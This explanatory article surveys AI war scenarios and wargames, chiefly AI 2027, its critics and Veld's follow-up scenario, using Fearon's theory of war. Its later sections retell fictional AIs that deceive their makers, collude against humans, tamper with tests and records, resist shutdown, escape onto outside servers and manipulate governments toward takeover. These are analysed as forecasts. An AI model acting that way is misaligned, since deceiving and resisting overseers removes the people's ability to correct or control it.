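# Scenarios and wargames of war between AI-empowered powers

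## What these works are and what they can show

Since about 2020, forecasters, think tanks, governments, game designers and novelists have imagined how states with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might fight a war or come close to one. The states are nearly always the United States and China. Some of these works are written stories, and others are games in which people, and lately AI models, play presidents, generals or heads of AI companies and see where their decisions lead.

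*The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World*, an August 2025 TIME article by Billy Perrigo, describes one of these games. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers met in Paris to play Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the team playing the United States blocked all exports of computer chips to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. But the game ended when, in the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

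### Chips, models and the race

Both teams in Paris were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. TIME's definition is stricter, requiring a system to do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller of the American research organisation RAND also requires that the system can improve itself without human help. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

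In many of the stories, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs once AI does the research that improves AI. Suppose a company builds a model as good as one of its own engineers. It can run a million copies day and night, and the copies design a better model, which does the next round of research faster. In the extreme version of this belief, as TIME describes it, the company makes a decade's worth of progress overnight. Researchers disagree about how far this can go before the copies run short of chips or have to wait for slow experiments. The answer matters a great deal in a story about war, because if the leader's advantage grows every week, a lead of a few months could become permanent.

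The AI race depends on compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, which comes from specialised chips that companies install in huge data centres. Training produces model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file has the model, so a rival that cannot afford the compute may still try to steal the weights.

Chip export controls are laws that forbid companies to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to a particular country. A state can use them to slow another's AI development without attacking its territory. The most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States supports. As long as Chinese firms can buy chips from those factories, a war over the island would cut off China's own supply. A total ban removes that reason for restraint, and Chinese leaders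 might then see a benefit in seizing the factories, or even in destroying them so that the United States loses them too. This is one possible explanation for the moderator's ruling in Paris.

### Why a state might attack a rising rival

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. It starts a preemptive war because it believes the other side is about to attack. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be lawful but that a merely preventive one usually is not.

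Either kind of war is hard to explain if leaders are at all rational. Both sides lose lives and money by fighting, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why states might still fail to reach one.

One reason is the commitment problem, the inability of a rising power to promise credibly that it will not exploit its later strength. No court or police force can enforce such a promise between states. On this account, a declining state may fight while it still can, even if it does not fear invasion, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow and worried about what Russia would then demand in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back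 there, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia would have little reason to keep its word. Fearon argues that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

This argument extends easily to AI. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was a year away from superintelligence, Washington could offer, perhaps sincerely, to share the benefits and leave China's government alone. Chinese leaders would still have to ask what would hold a far stronger America to that offer two years later. Fearon mentions one possible solution, which is for the rising state to give up some of the source of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. The equivalent for AI would be sharing the technology or slowing its development.

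Fearon's other reason is that states hide what they can do, with good reason. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had no good way to correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Advanced AI may be even harder to judge from outside, because a company can keep its most capable systems unreleased, and a state that shows off a new cyberweapon helps its rival block it.

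For this reason, Mueller puts more weight on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A state can go to war over a threat that does not exist. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses the 2003 invasion of Iraq as such a case. The Bush administration believed Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but he did not.

Accidents are the remaining route to war, and one that storytellers favour. Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues at RAND listed six ways AI might cause a war, including AI systems taking military action nobody intended and AI advisers giving leaders wrong or very hawkish advice. But Mueller also holds that accidents can start crises but not wars, and that the historical evidence for this is strong. If a drone fires by mistake, somebody still has to decide to go to war.

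The same RAND researchers think that none of the six is likely to set off a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear weapons make aggression so dangerous. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider a preventive war over AGI unlikely. They think the leader is more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than a rival is to start one to prevent that monopoly. Mueller points out that China might prefer to let the Americans develop AGI first and then copy them, in which case an attack would be self-defeating.

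Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and argued that AGI will not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions and the defender can use decoys or move its weapons at random. This is a strong argument about what AI can do but, as the Iraq case suggests, a weaker one about what a frightened government will believe.

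### Who decides what happens next

The works differ most in who controls the plot. In a story the author decides what happens, while in a game the players choose their moves and a person or system then determines the results. Designers call this last step adjudication.

| Kind of work | Who decides what happens next | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario forecast | The author, who offers one dated course of events as likely | Each step of an argument, in a form that readers can dispute and later check | Whether some course of events that the author left out was likelier |
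| Foresight scenario | The authors, who write several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities | Whether a plan holds up in all of them | Which future will come |
| Tabletop exercise | The players, in discussion, and a facilitator who rules on the results | Options, gaps and confusions that the players had not noticed | How often a real crisis would end the same way |
| Wargame | The players, then adjudicators, written rules or dice | Why players escalated or held back | Who would win a real war, or how likely one is |
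| Game played by language models | The models, and sometimes another model as adjudicator | How behaviour changes over many runs of one crisis | What human leaders would do |
| Fiction | The author, who mainly owes the reader a good story | What an unfamiliar kind of war might look like from inside | How likely that war is |

Wargames and tabletop exercises overlap in practice. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a lesson from the Hoover Institution, defines a wargame as having human players, an immersive scenario, binding rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. Many tabletop exercises would fit this definition, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) treats the tabletop exercise as a medium-sized wargame. Its smaller category is the decision game, which takes an hour or two and often needs no adjudication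 because the players only discuss what they would do. Its larger category is the full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

Games also differ in adjudication, which is how they decide the results of players' actions. In the simplest games, the facilitator announces what happened. Some designers use a "white cell", one or more people who only referee, so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of steering. Others roll a die or use a matrix, which scores an action by the resources a team has put behind it. A game can mix these methods. To understand why a game ended in war, it makes sense to look first at how it was adjudicated.

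### What a game is evidence of

There has never been a war between two nuclear powers armed with advanced AI, so there are no records of one to study. The main argument for wargames in *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) is that they let researchers watch people make decisions in situations that are rare or hard to observe.

Players sometimes learn things their superiors would rather not hear. In a conversation for the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider recalled the Sigma games that American officials played in the 1960s about Vietnam. The first game pointed to a war of many years that would draw in more than 500,000 American soldiers. General Curtis LeMay, who wanted strategic bombing, complained that the referees had underrated its effects, and those who favoured slow escalation also disliked the result. The officials played again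 that September and got much the same result. The actual deployment passed 500,000 in 1968.

The case is striking, but people are more likely to remember a game that anticipated a real event than one that pointed to a disaster that never came. PolicyEd says that wargames do not predict what will happen in a conflict, though they can help explain how and why a particular outcome came about. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) warns researchers that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because it has too many variables and nobody can be sure that behaviour in the game carries over to the real world.

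Wargames cannot be used to estimate the probability of war. Players know that nobody will die if they gamble, and caution is dull, so they may take more risks than they would in a real crisis. Designers also choose the starting point. A game that opens with a blockade will produce more wars than one that opens with a trade summit, but the number of wars is little guide to how often blockades happen. Organisers also rarely repeat a game from the same starting point, so there is rarely a proper sample.

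Then there is the question of who plays and who referees. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are candid about this in their own study, which covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising. The three people who ran the sessions had also helped to design the game, and then wrote up the results. They found their players largely by word of mouth, among people already interested in AI risk. They had also made AI progress in the game faster than they themselves expected, to jolt players into thinking that it might be fast. (Real progress then turned out closer to the sped-up version than to their own estimates, which is to the game's credit but was not the plan.)

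In Paris, the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, raised the odds of an invasion because he judged that a chip ban would make China more likely to attack. That was an assumption of the game, and the players' behaviour did not test it. The session did show how a group of well-informed people played once both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring them enormous power and riches. Within an hour, the American team had imposed a total chip ban. Later, with human-level AI in reach, no player spent anything on safety research in one turn. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to come away with a more visceral sense of how quickly things can go wrong, and a game can do that very well whether or not its assumptions are right.

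### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Written scenarios have a different weakness. The details that make a good one convincing also make it less likely to happen, because each is another thing that has to come true.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed how easily people judge a detailed scenario more likely than a more general one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher figures, which cannot be right, because every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break. The invasion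 made the scenario easier to believe because it supplied a reason for the break.

The arithmetic is harsh even when each step looks safe. Take a story of war over AI in five steps, and give each step an 80% chance of happening if the steps before it have happened:

| Step in the story | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| Beijing concludes that an American company is close to superintelligence | 80% |
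| China sabotages the company's data centres | 64% |
| Washington works out who did it | 51% |
| The United States answers with a missile strike | 41% |
| Neither side backs down, and war follows | 33% |

A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only about a one-in-three chance of happening, though most readers would call it plausible. Real scenarios have dozens of steps, and few authors would claim 80% for all of them.

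The 33% applies only to this path. War might also start over Taiwan, or through a blunder at sea unrelated to data centres, and the overall chance of war includes all of these routes. Showing that a particular scenario is improbable therefore doesn't show that war is improbable. The same calculation applies to hopeful scenarios, in which two rivals notice the danger in time, agree on limits, find a way to check them and then keep to them for years.

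## AI 2027 and the points at which it comes close to war

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, probably the most widely read scenario forecast about the AI race. It describes month by month how an American company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027 with a Chinese rival close behind. The publisher counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

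The story splits in October 2027 and has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everybody in 2030, and in the other most people end up safe and comfortable. The United States and China come close to war in both endings but never fight one.

### How the authors wrote it

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published AI 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario whose correct predictions included sweeping American controls on chip exports. His coauthors were Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

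AI 2027 went through many drafts, each written from scratch. Each draft started from the present, described the first few months, then what would happen next, and so on until it reached an ending. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people also shaped the story.

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, without setting out to reach it. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The race ending is therefore where their guesses led them, while the slowdown ending shows how they thought humans would most likely stay in control, if humans did so at all.

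*AI 2027* acknowledges that its later chapters are uncertain. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. They trusted the chapters up to the end of 2026 much more than the rest, and they compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. This uncertainty matters for the question of war because people make the decisions that bring the two countries close to it, mostly in 2027, while AIs make the decisions that bring peace, in 2028 and 2029.

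### From the theft to the strike plans

The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has only 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it in old or smuggled chips, so the General Secretary, China's leader, nationalises AI research, gathers the best researchers around DeepCent and sends over 80% of new chips to a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. The intelligence agencies prefer to steal OpenBrain's model weights, but they expect to get only one chance, so the leadership has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

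By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. China, which has waited until now, steals it in February. OpenBrain notices and tells the White House, and the President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By now 40% of China's AI compute sits in the new zone, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do little immediate damage. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

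These movements lead to nothing further, and the race speeds up. By August OpenBrain's AIs make its algorithmic research 25 times as fast as it would be without them, while DeepCent's AIs speed up its research 10 times. DeepCent is now only two months behind, but at 25 times normal speed OpenBrain makes about four years of ordinary progress in that time. Officials in Washington wonder whether a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless in a cyberwar.

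Much of what both governments do next follows from how the world's AI compute is divided at this point. American companies together have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. China has 10%, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. The White House draws up plans in case the American lead comes under threat. It could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres and raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. It also asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic strikes (physical attacks) on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

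The side preparing to bomb data centres here is ahead in AI. This fits the view of RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash that a country leading in AI is more likely to start a preventive war over AGI than a challenger is.

In Beijing, hawks want to act against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of American AI chips. Doves would rather try another theft. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success.

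In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive, and somebody leaks it to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using the model. If OpenBrain stops, DeepCent, the Chinese project, may catch up in two months. The government could protect the lead by crippling DeepCent, probably with physical strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but officials consider both options extreme. The committee splits 6–4, and the scenario's ending depends on which side wins.

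### The race ending

The committee votes to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. DeepCent slips to three months behind, and in November 2027 the General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He understands that an AI this advanced could help the Americans bring down his government, and Chinese researchers have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. The American public mostly favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and the race continues.

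In 2028 Agent-5, by then a trusted adviser to senior officials, convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. China's AIs tell their own side the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and the usual rules do not apply. By 2029 each country has swarms of tiny drones that can poison soldiers, new missiles that are harder to intercept, and new interceptors.

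The military build-up horrifies the rest of the world, but the two AIs are not really enemies. Early in 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, recognised what Agent-5 was doing because it would have done the same, and the two agreed to support each other against the humans. The weapons and the generals' fear are real, but the AIs have encouraged both because the build-up gives them factories and authority. In 2029 they propose peace, and the governments agree.

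### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. The company goes back to older models and builds a weaker one, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the two sides are roughly level. But the President has merged the leading American projects, so OpenBrain now has half the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent.

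China therefore expects to fall behind for good. Its leaders, who were already preparing to invade Taiwan, want both countries to slow down, and they are considering war if that does not happen. This is a very pure case of the reasoning Fearon described, since China is not yet behind and is thinking about war because of where it expects to be in a year.

Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency. The engineers think verification could work, but neither government fully believes them or wants to be seen giving in, and the talks produce nothing. Both sides keep hacking each other. American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow the company by about 25% in December and by 40% by February 2028.

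That month Safer-3, the latest American model, sets out three strategies for the President. America could hold back and let China overtake it, race until it was strong enough to crush China by force or destroy it from within, or offer a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted. Safer-3 warns that racing might provoke a war, perhaps a nuclear one, and China is already making vague threats. The President chooses to race anyway, under the slogan "We win, they lose". The reasoning is that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war goes nuclear.

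This is arguably the most dangerous moment in either ending, since an American president knowingly risks nuclear war to avoid a compromise. Both sides start to build robot armies. At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick, but they run a set of tests that the Americans suggest. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it has long been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests run. In July, without its government's knowledge, DeepCent-2 makes an offer to Safer-4, the newest American model.

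### Who makes the peace

Human negotiators in *AI 2027* fail every time they try to reach a deal. In both endings, superintelligent AIs make the deal, and Chinese leaders do not know what they are agreeing to.

| | Race ending, 2029 | Slowdown ending, July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4, loyal to the Americans, and DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| Why Chinese leaders accept | They expect the arms race to end and a new AI to look after both nations | The public treaty gives China almost everything it wants |
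| Why American leaders accept | They believe the same | Safer-4 has told them about the real bargain, which favours them |
| What the AIs have really agreed | To build a successor that serves them both and not humanity | Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and a free hand on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest |
| Fate of China | Its people die with everyone else's in 2030 | Its AIs help to overthrow the government without bloodshed in 2030, and elections follow |
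| Fate of humanity | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then hunts down the survivors | Poverty ends, and a small group of people controls the AIs and, through them, the world |

Both deals use the same enforcement method. The two AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to uphold the treaty. The countries then gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1, and each checks that the other is keeping pace. Once most of the chips on both sides have been replaced, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to overcome the AI running on most of its own chips.

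This is an ingenious answer to the commitment problem. Consensus-1 is in effect the police force that Fearon's states lack, since it operates inside both countries and neither government can call it off. But the method works only if the builders can give an AI exactly the goals they intend, which *AI 2027* accepts is impossible today. In the race ending, the AIs learn to do this before people do, and use the skill for themselves.

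In the slowdown ending, peace depends at least as much on deception as on enforcement. DeepCent-2 has betrayed the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra percent of the resources in space. If Beijing had known this in July 2028, it would have had strong reason to fight while it still could. It signs because it believes the treaty is fair, and it discovers the betrayal two years later, when its AI systems sabotage the attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests.

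AI 2027 does not explain why China holds back between December 2027, when it is considering war, and the following July, while the sabotage gets worse and America openly tries to win. By the end of that period, China's leaders may be taking advice from an AI that has plans of its own and nothing to gain from a war. But for the first few months, the restraint has to come from the human leaders.

### "War, a deal, or effective surrender"

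AI 2027 concludes in its summary that the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". It predicts that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disarm or coerce a rival with acceptable losses, and that other countries will foresee this and press for an agreement. If they do not get one, they may fight rather than give in.

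The endings are hard to sort into these categories. The slowdown ending has a treaty, but China loses its government and America ends up running a world federation under the name of the United Nations, so "effective surrender" describes the result better. In the race ending, both governments believe they have made a deal, but both have surrendered to the AIs. War is the only one of the three outcomes that AI 2027 never shows.

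Alexander explained the thinking behind the claim in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose Russia had heard that America would have nuclear weapons within a year. Russia could have surrendered or tried something desperate to destroy the programme. America would have had a strong incentive to use its advantage before Russia caught up. Alexander thinks China would face the same choice if it expected America to reach superintelligence three months earlier than China, and might strike American data centres. In the best case, fear of this would push both sides into a deal.

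The real history of the bomb counts against this argument. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945, and Alexander notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union neither surrendered nor signed an arms control treaty before testing its own bomb in 1949. This was a fourth outcome, in which the leading country held back and its rival caught up. Alexander could reply that superintelligence leaves far less time for catching up, and that the leading country might find it easier to use because it could bring down a rival government without killing anyone. Both replies depend on the advantage being decisive, and Fearon doubts that AGI would let anyone safely disarm a nuclear power.

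### Why China leaves Taiwan alone

Many readers found it hard to believe that China would lose the race without moving against Taiwan. Max Harms raised this objection in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic. He mostly admired the scenario but found it unrealistically smooth. He thought China might well be blockading Taiwan by August 2027, and he could imagine naval fighting escalating into nuclear war.

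In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a writer called Yitzi has China invade in late 2026, because old and smuggled chips are not enough to keep up with OpenBrain. Together with a stock market crash and public protests, the conflict delays the intelligence explosion into the next decade. (Hence the title, which is optimistic only from the point of view of people who do not want AGI soon.)

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* replies that this could happen. It supposes that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. A story that always follows the most likely path leaves out all three, because each is less likely than not. Yet if they are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one occurs.

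This is a fair defence of the method, and it also means that the peace in *AI 2027* is not a prediction of peace. But the defence treats a war over Taiwan as an outside shock, like a market crash, when the AI race in the story gives China a reason to invade. If the chance of war was 30% at the start, it should be much higher by December 2027, when China's leaders are considering war over AI and have already been preparing an invasion.

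A war could also begin for other reasons. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a long war over Iran would give Beijing an opportunity. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts of AI progress for never mentioning a conflict.

### Whether China would fall behind

Other critics think AI 2027 underrates China. Harms doubts that Chinese leaders feel they are falling behind or would suddenly "wake up" to AI in 2026. He expects them to be content to follow closely, stealing algorithmic ideas but not wasting valuable spies on model weights. He thinks China could be level or even ahead by August 2027, because it would have pooled its efforts while the American companies were still competing with each other.

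The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that America wins because it has more compute. The best chips come from Taiwan, and TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, which puts it within America's sphere of influence. The AI Futures Project expects China's national project to have 10% of the world's compute and the leading American project to have 15–20%, even if China concentrates its compute more effectively.

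If compute decides the race and America gets most of its chips from Taiwan, about a hundred miles off the Chinese coast, then cutting off the supply looks like China's best move. The timing in AI 2027 partly explains why China doesn't attack. By August 2027 an attack would stop deliveries of new chips, but the Americans would keep the ones they had, and superintelligence is only months away. An attack would have made much more sense in 2026, when Chinese officials discussed it and their leaders chose espionage instead.

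Harms also objects to the single American leader, since the top companies are so close together. The authors replied that most industries have a leader and that even a short lead becomes large during an intelligence explosion. But they later wrote another scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month.

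Countries other than the United States and China hardly affect the plot. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, and in the slowdown ending it hints at "strategic countermeasures" that never come. European leaders hold summits and call for an AI project of their own. Russia's small role seems implausible, given that it has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States and as much to fear from an American monopoly as China does. Harms thinks an AI threatened with shutdown would try to escape, and that India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might gladly shelter it in return for its help. Washington would then have a reason to threaten a country that had no serious AI project of its own.

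### Whether the AIs would bargain so easily

Harms does agree with AI 2027 in expecting superintelligent AIs to see that war is wasteful and to divide the resources fairly between them.

Fearon's point that states gain by hiding what they can do gives some reason for doubt. DeepCent-2 has deceived its own makers for months, so Safer-4 has little reason to trust its account of its own strength. AI 2027 says that the two AIs divide the resources by something like a game-theoretic calculation, but this would require accurate figures, and the story does not explain where the AIs get them. Alexander is more tentative in his blog post, where he asks whether AIs might be smart enough to make every mutually beneficial trade and whether this could end war, but leaves both questions open.

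The slowdown ending also depends on people catching Agent-4 in time. The commenter Wei Dai asked why an AI that ran the company's cybersecurity would not notice that it had been found out and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out, but he accepted that readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. Harms doubts that ending for several reasons and says it is full of "wildly optimistic miracles". If Wei Dai and Harms are right, the only peace left in *AI 2027* is a deal between two misaligned AIs at humanity's expense.

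In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes the race ending for giving the AI extraordinary powers while the people defending themselves against it gain almost none. He argues that if the defenders had comparable technology, extinction would be far from certain.

Human diplomacy achieves nothing in either ending. Harms warns against assuming that binding agreements are impossible and calls it urgent to slow down and find ways to work together. He suspects, though, that only a global moratorium would work and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. Plan A, a follow-up by the same authors published in July 2026, takes up the subject. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on an agreement to regulate AI jointly, which an American president proposes and China accepts.

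## Other written forecasts of a US–China AI race

In *AI 2027*, one American company is a few months ahead of one Chinese rival, and human diplomats fail to stop the race. Four other works start from different conditions or have governments make different choices. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that America should greatly widen its lead. In Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, no single American company leads. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, has Washington and Beijing slow down together. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI compare four paths that governments might take and consider only one acceptably safe.

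| Work | Starting conditions | Moment of greatest danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | AGI by about 2027, with poor security at American companies and China still able to compete | An intelligence explosion with China only months behind | A coalition of democracies leads by years and sets the rules |
| Veld's scenario | Three American companies within a month of each other, and China six months behind | Iran bombs an American company's data centre, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war | Three AIs make a deal, and America later leads a world government |
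| *AI 2040: Plan A* | America well ahead in 2029, with superintelligence about a year away | A collapse of the deal after years of building data centres | Superintelligence arrives in 2040, under joint regulation |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Companies racing under light regulation, with no reliable way to control superintelligence | Somebody builds superintelligence anyway | Probable extinction, unless countries agree to halt |

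### Aschenbrenner's case for a wide lead

Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that looked for ways to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to Aalborg University. He published his essay *Situational Awareness* two months later. He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence roughly a year after that, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He wrote that America would be in an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party if it was lucky, and in an all-out war if it was unlucky.

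Aschenbrenner's essay is now mostly of historical interest, but its argument for a government AGI project still shapes the debate, and Barnett and Scher based one of their four paths partly on it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay's forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would speed up every field of science and so give its owner a decisive military advantage. He illustrated this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with more modern weapons routed Iraq's large army within weeks. He argued that no government would leave such a technology to a start-up for long, and that the companies could not keep out foreign spies without government help. He thought the theft of model weights would immediately wipe out America's lead.

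He expected the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily rather than simply be seized by the government, with Congress providing trillions of dollars. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed. America would bring in other democracies, much as it shared work on the atomic bomb with Britain under the 1943 Quebec Agreement. The coalition would then set up a system to stop the technology from spreading, like the one for nuclear weapons.

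The size of the lead matters because safety work takes time. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee hesitates to stop using Agent-4 because China is only two months behind. With a three-year lead, it could accept the delay. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of years would make the world more stable as well as the AI safer, presumably because a rival that far behind could not hope to win with a last-minute sprint.

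This argument is convincing about safety but less so about war. A rival three years behind still has its nuclear weapons, and it can see the gap widening long before then. On Fearon's account of preventive war, the rival has most reason to attack while the gap is widening, as China considers doing in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Trying to build a wide lead could therefore start a war, even if the lead might keep the peace once it existed.

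### Veld's four-way race

Veld made two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4, OpenBrain's misaligned model, resists attempts to shut it down. Kokotajlo comments that Agent-4's failure to resist in the original was a flaw.

In September 2027 Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it. It helps run the company's cybersecurity, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. In China, the copy secretly starts working with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks in America, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and concludes that Agent-4 is not, but Agent-4 has doctored its own records and the human experts cannot be sure which model is right. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway. By then China has the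 better AI, so the US government transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

DeepCent also stops using Agent-4, but copies have already escaped to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. In November Agent-4 publishes its own weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up.

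Washington threatens sanctions against any country that accepts. It also offers 15% of America's AI compute to countries that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. America's closest allies take the offer at once, but more than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. They reason that taking it would make them dependent on America, while Agent-4 runs on their own machines. Harms had raised a similar possibility in his review of *AI 2027*.

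Some of these governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drones and cruise missiles, and it hacks into the weapons of other governments, but it never gets into anyone's nuclear command systems. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other.

On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits a large Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. (Aschenbrenner had wanted the big data centres built in America, not in Middle Eastern autocracies.) Iran promises more attacks until America stops advancing its AI, and Russia and China warn that they might respond with nuclear weapons. American leaders have just regained the lead and are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them to take the threats seriously, because the AIs influencing the other governments do not fear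 retaliation as human leaders would. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further.

This restraint makes a world war less likely, so the two misaligned AIs offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. The Chinese AI gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% for America and its allies. The misaligned AIs are the weaker side, but they get three quarters because they are more willing to gamble. Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything.

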